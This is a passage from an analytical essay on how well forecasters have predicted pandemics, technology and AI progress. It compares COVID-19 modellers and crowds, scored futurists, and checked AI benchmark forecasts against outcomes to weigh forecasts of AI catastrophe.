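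These modellers look overconfident on some ranges but not on others. In mid-March the survey team published an 80% range of 7,061 to 24,180 cases for 22 March, and the count reached 33,404. Recchia and colleagues note that the count a week later, 139,061, was above the highest figure given by 15 of the 18 modellers. But the 90% ranges in the later paper contained the outcome in all 13 weeks, and McAndrew and Reich think those ranges may have been too wide.

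The modellers predicted the year's death toll, which mattered more, better than they predicted the next week's case count. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, their combined forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 46% chance of more than 250,000. The count reached 336,802. A model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000. So longer-range forecasts are not always worse. The next week's case count depended on the spread of testing, while the year's death toll depended more on how contagious and deadly the virus was, which the modellers understood.

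McAndrew and Reich also tried giving more weight to modellers with better scores in earlier weeks. This brought no significant improvement, because hardly any modellers forecast consistently well. The result is a reason not to rely on short track records, although with only 48 scorable questions the study could easily have missed real differences in skill.

### Forecasting crowds and computer models

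Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join, took part in the last four surveys. On four multiple-choice questions, Metaculus reports an average Brier score of 0.30 for its forecasters and 0.66 for the modellers, on the original scale from 0 to 2. On four numerical questions, the average error was 11.2% for the Metaculus forecasters and 25.8% for the modellers.

Eight questions is a very small sample, and most of the gap on the numerical ones comes from the question about Georgia. Metaculus attributes to the modellers a forecast of 1,044 cases a day, against an outcome of 659. But McAndrew and Reich report 1,044 for the case in which Georgia loosened its restrictions, and the modellers' other forecast, 487, was much closer. Without Georgia, the average errors are about 13% for Metaculus and 15% for the modellers. The modellers came closer than Metaculus on deaths by the end of the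 year. In early May their median forecast was 256,000 and Metaculus's was 197,000, and the official count was 379,705.

Few independent scores exist for superforecasters' COVID-19 forecasts. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Post-COVID Reopening* (2022) describes four cases, including the return of professional sport and the Tokyo Olympics. The company chose these cases itself, so they are not a track record, but their subjects fit its vice president's claim to Law that human forecasters do best when the outcome depends on what people and governments decide. But Law's article also reports that Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious disease specialist, saw a "good chance" of a vaccine by the end of 2020. The superforecaster Steve Roth, giving his own opinion rather than the team's forecast, thought this unrealistic and expected one in mid-2021. Vaccinations began in December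 2020.

Each week, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of deaths from many research teams and combined them. Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021, using a score that penalises both wide ranges and missing the outcome. Their baseline assumed that next week's deaths would equal last week's, and nine of the other models did no better.

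The combined forecast had 39% less error than the baseline. It was the only forecast to rank in the top half more than three quarters of the time, though it was rarely the best for a given week and place. Nobody knew which model would do well next, so averaging the models was safer than picking one.

Errors grew quickly with the horizon. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at that range were 2.9 to 4 times their errors at one week. Most models predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling, because they tended to extend the current trend. In some surges, even the combined forecast's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Averaging could not remove an error that most of the models shared, nor would it if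 forecasters of AI all assumed that progress would continue at its present rate.

McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022), in *Chimeric forecasting*, collected forecasts of US cases and deaths from 68 Metaculus users and 323 Good Judgment Open users between January and June 2021, and compared them with forecasts from 46 such models. Individual people did slightly worse than individual models, but the combined human forecast was about as good as the combined models. Adding the human forecasts to the models' forecasts improved predictions of cases but not of deaths. Cases and deaths were both falling for most of the period, so the study gives little evidence of how well people would forecast a new surge.

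*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) found a similar split. In forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd had 11% less error than the combined models on cases and 26% more on deaths. Deaths follow cases after a delay, so a model can work out many of them from infections already reported, while new cases depend on what people do next. The crowd was small and hardly a test of generalists. A typical forecast combined six people, most participants came from a centre for epidemic modelling, and over half called themselves experts. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with a public contest, found people and models about equally good on both cases and deaths.

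Familiarity with a disease also seems to matter. Bosse and colleagues' German and Polish study cites earlier work in which people beat models at forecasting two American flu seasons but did slightly worse than models on an outbreak of chikungunya, a disease then almost unknown in the Americas. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers one familiar disease and one unfamiliar one, but it fits the view that human judgment is less reliable when there are few similar cases to learn from.

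### Whether a pandemic will start

All these studies began after the virus had appeared, when forecasters had daily counts, a growth rate and soon a rough fatality rate. Forecasting whether a pandemic will start is a different task, and a closer parallel to forecasting an AI catastrophe. Tetlock made a similar distinction when he told Law that experts had been very good at warning of the basic danger, while talented amateurs seemed better at putting probabilities on events once the crisis was under way.

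Public health specialists had warned of a pandemic for years, but their warnings were too general to score. Base rates roughly indicate what a sensible forecaster might have said. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, counts four natural pandemics in the past hundred years: COVID-19, HIV/AIDS and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968. That makes 4% a year, or about 34% per decade. The group's own forecasts for the next ten years ranged from 10% to 30%, with a combined estimate of 22%. At the end of 2019, the same count would have been three, which gives 3% for 2020 and 26% for the decade.

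COVID-19 does not show that 3% was the right estimate. Suppose Ruth had put the chance of a pandemic in 2020 at 3% and Paul had put it at 0.3%. The pandemic is a good reason to trust Ruth more than Paul, because she gave it ten times the probability. But by the same reasoning, someone who had said 30% would deserve ten times more credit than Ruth, even though pandemics have never been anywhere near that frequent. As with Tetlock's questions about nuclear war, a single outcome cannot show who judged the risk best. Pandemic estimates, though, can be checked against at least a century of records.

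Forecasts about pandemics may remain unresolved even after a pandemic occurs. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at a July 2008 conference in Oxford about disasters before 2100. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a single engineered pandemic would kill at least a million people. COVID-19 killed more than that, but nobody has established that it was engineered, and the deadline is still more than 70 years away.

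### Biological risk from AI

Forecasters have since estimated the risk that AI will help people cause an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of specialists on a particular virology test. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Both groups thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk.

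Most participants expected AI to match the specialists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI, despite the experts' knowledge of biology and the superforecasters' record in geopolitics.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, taken after o3 had met the condition. The median estimate was again 0.3%, rather than the 1.5% that the experts' earlier forecast might have suggested. The comparison is rough because the panel was different and the question also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, it is a reason for caution about forecasts of the form "if AI can do this, the risk will be that". People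 may take the condition less seriously once it has come true, perhaps because they decide that the test measured less than they had thought.

Forecasters in the later survey also predicted the results of a trial of whether AI helped novices with laboratory work. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with access to AI would succeed, but only 5% did. Superforecasters came closest with 16%, and virologists were furthest off with 40%, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Within about a year, forecasters had underestimated AI's performance on a test and overestimated its practical help.

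Forecasters' accuracy on the trial had little to do with their views about the larger risk. The 15 most accurate forecasters put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, close to the full group's 0.3%. The middle half of all the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. The forecasters also predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Repeat trials could test those predictions, but forecasts of rare events such as an outbreak are much harder to test.

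## Technology: decades of predictions checked against events

Predictions about technology are closer to AI in subject than predictions about elections or epidemics, and many of them looked decades ahead. But hardly anyone made them with scoring in mind, so researchers have had to read old books and reports, decide what each statement meant and check whether it came true. The share they judged correct ranges from 14% to 76%, and much of that gap probably comes from differences in the scoring rules.

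### Four studies and their scoring rules

The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist. They named a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges rate each innovation from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A prediction counted as right if it averaged 2 or lower, where 2 meant a good prediction that had come true.

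Two other studies scored the date as well as the event. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, drew on a project that checked 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same method to 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from population to space travel. In both studies, a forecast was right if

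|actual year − predicted year| ≤ 0.3 × (predicted year − year of the forecast)

A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 was therefore right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources, including a war novel, and asked ten senior US Army technologists to score each from 0 to 1. The scoring rule was more generous, giving a forecast full marks if anyone in a technologically developed country had tested a finished system, put one on sale or used one, even experimentally.

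| Study | Predictions | Horizon | Rule | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations from *The Year 2000* | 33 years | Judges' average rating | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts with dates | Up to 10 years | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts with dates | 11 years or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts | 10 years or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 37% |
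| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts | 20–30 years | Exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% (average score) |

Kott and Perconti note that their figure is far higher than 14%, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because their window would run from 2013 to 2027.

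Kott and Perconti also left out vague statements and removed caveats, so "possible, if research goes well" became a plain prediction. Their list contains forecasts that contradict each other. In one source, the forecast was that a gunship would carry an electromagnetic gun, and in another it was that no aircraft or ground vehicle would, so at least one had to be wrong regardless of what either author knew about the technology.

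### Subjects, methods and horizons

Forecasts about computing did better than others. In Albright's study, about 80% of the predictions on computers and communications came true, compared with less than about half in every other field. The judges rated the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to people's homes among the best forecasts, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives among the worst. Albright argues that computing forecasts did better because computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with an average score of 0.87 for sensors, communications and other information technology and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour.

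This result is only partly encouraging for forecasts about AI, because fast progress can inflate such scores. If a prediction counts as right whenever the technology has arrived by the deadline, most predictions that a technology will exist come true in a fast-moving field, even those that badly underestimate the pace. Fye and colleagues penalised forecasters for expecting progress too late and still found better accuracy for computers and robots. Some of the advantage is therefore probably real, though they could not explain it.

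Mullins also compared methods. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend were right 48% of the time, computer models 38%, scenarios 30% and expert opinion 16%. But nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by RAND, and a single NASA report supplied half of the successes for numerical trends. Some of the RAND predictions were odd, such as that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. The comparison may therefore reflect a weak report and a strong one rather than a difference between methods, so the low score for expert opinion may not carry over to forecasts of AI catastrophe, which rest largely on expert opinion.

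Expert opinion scored 17%, even after Mullins had removed the most extreme misses, while an uninformed guess would be right 21% of the time. Mullins nevertheless concludes that every method beats guessing. Mullins tested each method by assuming it was at least as good as guessing and rejecting that assumption only if there was strong evidence against it. With only 58 expert forecasts, the lack of such evidence is only weak support for the claim that experts beat guessing.

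The studies disagree about whether accuracy falls as the forecast horizon lengthens. Fye and colleagues found a steep fall beyond ten years. Mullins found none, with 34% of forecasts right at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. This steady rate doesn't mean that distant forecasts were as precise as near ones, because the window for success widens with the horizon, from six years for a ten-year forecast to 18 years for a thirty-year one. Both studies used this rule, so it can't explain their disagreement. They may disagree only because they covered different documents and subjects.

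### Why the old data settle so little

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, paid for Mullins's study to learn how far it could trust long-range forecasts. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) concludes that it is hard to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises, and advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

The most basic problem is vague wording. The 1964 RAND report predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that can only pass an IQ test. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over in 2000, but the two sources that Mullins's team found disagreed, and one counted from age 15. The team could verify only 435 of 761 forecasts, and nobody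 knows whether the rest were more or less accurate.

Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. But Kahn and Wiener left some clues about their confidence, which Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, pieces together. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations at even odds, "give or take a factor of five", which means up to about 83%. So they presumably put the main hundred above that. If they gave each one 90% and 45 came true, their Brier score would be

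0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

A forecaster who gave every prediction a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. By this measure Kahn and Wiener were far too confident, though they also wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

The missing probabilities matter for AI risk because the disagreement in the 2022 tournament was between a 3% and a 0.38% chance of extinction. Unqualified predictions that some technology will exist, half of them right, cannot show whether anyone can distinguish between probabilities that low.

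There is also usually no baseline. Nobody asked ordinary educated people in 1967 what they thought of Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations, so nobody can say how many were obvious. Most forecasters had weak incentives to be accurate, because they had no reason to think anyone would check. None of the four studies compared people with proven accuracy against specialists, the comparison that would help in deciding whose forecasts about AI to believe.

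Muehlhauser observes that people who think long-range forecasting works tend to list old predictions that look prescient, while skeptics tend to list embarrassing ones. Neither side counts the predictions that nobody remembers.

Accurate long-range forecasting may still be possible. Muehlhauser cites unpublished data from the Good Judgment Project in which superforecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as they were 125 days before. Ordinary forecasters were close to chance at 375 days. This is consistent with the best forecasters losing accuracy slowly, but the data cover only about a year.

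### The dispute over futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid selective memory by choosing forecasters before knowing their record. He asked Leech and Yagudin of Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction rather than for being right. Arb gathered about a third of their nonfiction, extracted the predictions and worked with contractors to score them. Most predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

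*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Its percentages leave out ambiguous cases, so the table adds the range from counting all of those as wrong to counting them all as right. "Difficult" predictions are ones that went beyond the trends of the time or were oddly detailed.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right | Range with ambiguous cases | Share right, difficult ones |
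|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35–56% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40–54% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28–39% | 6% |

Karnofsky rates Asimov's predictions as impressive, Clarke's as solid and Heinlein's as bad. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky concludes that the three writers were far from infallible but, except perhaps for Heinlein, were not guessing blindly. He thinks modern forecasts about AI deserve more trust because people put far more work into them.

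Karnofsky had a stake in this conclusion because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. The conclusion also depends on how hard the predictions were to make, which Arb's scorers had to guess decades later. In comments on the post, one reader suggested that only science fiction writers with reasonably good foresight come to be regarded as classic, which would bring back the selection problem. Another expected the modern reports to be less accurate than Asimov because their authors want to look respectable.

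The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored those whose predictions were old and clear enough to check. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu blames a habit of applying one big idea, usually exponential growth, to every subject while knowing little about it. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within a decade they would gain more than a year every year. The true rate was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

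These futurists resemble Tetlock's hedgehogs. The people Luu found more accurate knew their field deeply and learned from their mistakes. One of them, the programmer Steve Yegge, was right about half the time. But Luu chose this group from memory, picking people already known to have decent records, so it is weak evidence that expertise leads to accuracy. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones, so a percentage means little without some measure of how difficult the predictions were.

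Luu and Arb scored different people, so their figures do not directly conflict. Kurzweil's record better shows how much a score depends on the scorer. A widely repeated claim, which Luu traces to an article by Peter Diamandis, is that 127 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions (86%) were correct or essentially correct. Luu scored the list the article cited and got 7%. Karnofsky cites other assessments of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. In those, about as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

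Kurzweil's next prediction would deserve trust if his record were 86% and doubt if it were 7%. The independent scores make the higher figure hard to believe, but they leave a wide range of plausible figures. Karnofsky's more modest point holds even on Luu's figures, since some people did make specific predictions about technology that came true. Those successes are enough to reject the view that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future, but they don't show how much weight a particular forecast deserves.

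### How two fair scorers can disagree

Around 1949, Heinlein predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a continent-wide radar network. Radar now covers whole continents, computers track the flights, and autopilots fly airliners for most of their journey. But human controllers still give the instructions, and human pilots carry them out.

Fair scorers could disagree about Heinlein's prediction. One might judge whether he understood where aviation was heading, and would call the prediction ambiguous or give it half marks. In 1949 it was not obvious that computers would have any part in flying, and he got the radar, the scale and the automation roughly right. Another scorer might judge the literal wording and mark the prediction wrong, because Heinlein wrote "all aircraft" and "controlled", and neither is accurate.

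Arb first marked this prediction as right, apparently because of autopilots and a US Air Force command post. A reader objected that Heinlein had meant active control by a central computer. Arb's data collector agreed that the score was a mistake and changed it to ambiguous, but the reader still considered the prediction a complete miss. The reader also pointed out that Heinlein wrote in 1980 that such a system "ought to be built", which suggests that the more literal reading is closer to what he meant.

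Regrading one prediction from right to wrong would lower Heinlein's overall share of correct predictions only from 32% to 30%. The same change matters more in small groups. Asimov had five right and one wrong among the difficult technological predictions with definite dates, so regrading one of the five would lower that score from 83% to 67%.

Such disagreements are common. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had an AI model extract and rescore Asimov's predictions from one newspaper article. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that matched Arb's, and its scores were generally harsher.

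### Too early and too late

Old technology forecasts erred in both directions, so a forecaster can't correct for their errors by always expecting more change or always expecting less. The economist Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, writes that Kahn's institute expected far more change than came in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life, and that electronics was the only area where someone extending the trends of 1966 would have expected too little. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007), in *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, describe a similarly mixed record for American manufacturing forecasts. Systems for integrating factory equipment fell short of 1980s forecasts, while the internet spread much faster than forecasters in the 1990s expected.

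Fye and colleagues and Mullins both report that forecasters were as likely to name a date that was too early as one that was too late, but this comparison covers only events that happened. In Mullins's study, 187 of the 423 forecasts analysed had no date of fulfilment, so they could not count as too early. Leaving out such forecasts can be misleading. The 19 expert forecasts that came true did so about six years sooner than the experts had expected, on average, which makes the experts look too cautious, but that average excludes the other 39 expert forecasts, which had no date of fulfilment.

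These studies also have an opposite gap. They started with predictions and checked whether those came true, so they could not count technologies that nobody had predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than any of their difficulties with scoring. If both gaps were filled, the record would contain more predictions of things that never came and more technologies that nobody foresaw, and it is unclear which would dominate.

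There is no standard correction in this record to apply to AI. Forecasters have recently underestimated AI, but those in the 2022 tournament also overestimated progress in climate technology. A correction that suits one field can make forecasts worse in another, or in the same field a few decades later. According to Luu, the physicist Gerard O'Neill studied why earlier futurists had gone wrong and decided that one of their great mistakes was to underestimate spaceflight. In the early 1980s he therefore predicted that by about 2010 there would be many space colonies, with more under construction every year.

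## AI progress: the direct record since 2021

Nobody has a direct record of forecasting catastrophes caused by AI, but many people now have one of forecasting AI's capabilities. Capability forecasts resolve quickly because researchers regularly test the best AI systems. Since 2021, superforecasters, AI researchers and heads of AI companies have all made forecasts that have now resolved. Most of them underestimated how fast AI would improve, though some groups did well and a few people overestimated it.

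Earlier predictions were mostly about when AI would match human intelligence, and they gave later forecasters good reason to be sceptical. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 of these predictions, dating back to the 1950s. The experts' dates were much like those of non-experts and like older dates that had already passed. Over a third of the predictors expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years from the time they were writing.

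### The first contests

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. One was MATH, which uses problems from school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the middle of 2022, but the score reached 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on a test of general knowledge, though by much less, and slightly overestimated progress in protecting image recognition from deliberate tampering. Participants in the 2022 tournament on existential risk also underestimated progress on several benchmarks.

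A larger contest on Metaculus had more mixed results. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) tested the forecasts for bias by checking whether outcomes fell in the upper half of the forecasters' ranges as often as in the lower half. Prieto found no evidence of bias in the 69 questions as a whole.

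But the overall result combines errors in opposite directions. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the value of technology companies, though that could be chance. Some of the overestimates have little to do with AI. One set of questions was about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends partly on conference deadlines. The tournament therefore doesn't prove that forecasters always underestimate AI, nor does the overall result show that they judged its capabilities well.

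The forecasts on AI questions were also not very accurate. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. A forecaster who spreads the probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. The AI scores were low despite prize money, though Prieto acknowledges that the questions may have been harder or attracted less effort. Forecasts that were too high were often far too high. Among these, more outcomes fell in the bottom tenth of the predicted distribution than in the next four tenths combined, where a calibrated forecaster would have four times as many. Accuracy was no worse on questions about two years ahead than on those less than a year ahead, but that is a narrow range for judging how the time horizon affects accuracy.

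### Forecasts for 2025

The best results come from a survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025. It drew 421 forecasters, mostly through a newsletter and social media. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the results, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table compares the survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes.

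| Benchmark | Kind of task | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple office work on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with known answers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

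(On RE-Bench, 1 is the score of human experts. The starting scores include OpenAI's o3 model, which came out while the survey was open and raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.)

Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right, and one was too high. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the outcome stood at 66.3%, but the corrected figure of 72.6% doubles the miss to about 13 points. Even so, the median forecaster correctly expected large improvements on all five tests in a single year, and the forecasts were not generally too low.

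Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. One year of results couldn't settle their disagreement about the next ten or twenty years. Three quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, but being right about FrontierMath is even weaker evidence for that view than for a view about timelines.

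The survey also had questions closer to AI risk. OpenAI rated its own models as low, medium, high or critical risk in several areas, and the forecasters gave the chance that each rating would rise. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability of models to act on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. (OpenAI dropped a fourth area, persuasion.) The Brier score of the median forecasts is therefore

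((0.6 − 1)² + (0.3 − 1)² + (0.65 − 1)²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to show that these people were bad at judging risk, and a company's rating of its own product is not a measure of harm. But this is a poorer result than theirs on benchmarks, and most of the error comes from the weapons question, where they doubted that AI could give non-experts much help. Forecasters in the 2025 biosecurity study made a similar mistake when they expected AI to match virologists only after 2030.

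The forecasters were most surprised by revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue scaled up to a year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The forecasters had been given an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion in the survey, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure would still have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

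### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

AI Digest's volunteers were self-selected, and few had a forecasting record in other fields. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025, is a better test of whether track records carry over because specialists and proven forecasters answer the same questions. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes monthly surveys of leading AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records. The panel answers some questions more than once, so researchers can see how its forecasts change as AI improves.

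The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared forecasts by the panel and others with what had happened, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
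| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need to do them. Todd's forecasts for the first two benchmarks in the table were much too low, but higher than most of the panel's.

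According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If skill in geopolitical forecasting carried over fully, one would expect superforecasters to have been the most accurate. Their general habits of reasoning did not make up for knowing less about AI, or for whatever else made them expect slower progress.

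There are two reasons for caution about that ranking. Todd chose which results to discuss, and a finding that AI moved fast supports his March 2025 argument that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030. He was also writing in October, but most of the forecasts were for the end of 2026. A forecast is clearly too low as soon as the score passes it, but one that is too high can't be identified until the deadline, so scoring an unfinished year makes underestimates look more common than they are. One of Todd's own forecasts, revenue of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may still turn out too high. Timing can't explain away the benchmark results, though, since the LiveCodeBench Pro score passed his forecast a year early and was more than twice as high.

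The two sets of forecasts can also be compared on FrontierMath. The AI Digest crowd, answering around the start of 2025, expected 40% by the end of 2025 and was right. Todd, answering in August, expected 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the LEAP panel expected less. The people who foresaw the rise had no special record in geopolitics. They were enthusiasts who followed AI closely and already believed it was moving fast, a belief that would have made them too optimistic if progress had stalled.

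Company leaders have a worse record in another tally, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). It lists 11 prominent public predictions, of which five had come due by September 2026. The only correct one was that AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably the rashest, and counts one that comes true a few months late as a miss. Todd is more forgiving. His rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders expect within six months tends to happen in six to 18 months, which still makes them the most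 accurate group he considers.

### Unsolved mathematics

The largest errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

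Other people with better information did little better. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027, and the top forecasters gave their 5% in the summer of 2026, only months before the solution came. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". One correct bold prediction is weak evidence of Schmidt's skill, because when enough people make bold predictions, somebody will usually be right.

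Todd had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions whose answers people already know, as on FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Many people found that distinction convincing, and there was no past case to test it against because AI had never solved such a problem. Forecasts of AI catastrophe also have no past case to test them against. Some people who give low odds point out that nothing like it has happened, but in August 2026 AI had never solved a Millennium Problem either. What Musk predicted for 2025 would also have been a first, and it didn't happen. The mathematics results are a good reason to distrust very low probabilities that rest only on a lack of precedent, but they don't show how much higher the probabilities should be.

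### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd traces many of his misses to a choice between two trends. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. A measure that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every eight months grows less than threefold. A forecaster unsure which trend will hold might predict fivefold growth, and Todd's forecasts often fell about halfway between the two trends. The hedge was sensible, since runs of unusually fast progress often end and good forecasters in most fields are right to expect this, but AI stayed on the faster trend.

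A more technical mistake is to read percentage scores as if they rose in a straight line. When a score goes from 2% to 4%, it looks as though AI has gained two points and will gain another two in the next period. Todd argues that the improvement is better understood as a doubling, so that going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A score can't keep doubling past 100%, so it is more exact to double the odds of a correct answer:

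p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × 2^(t/d)

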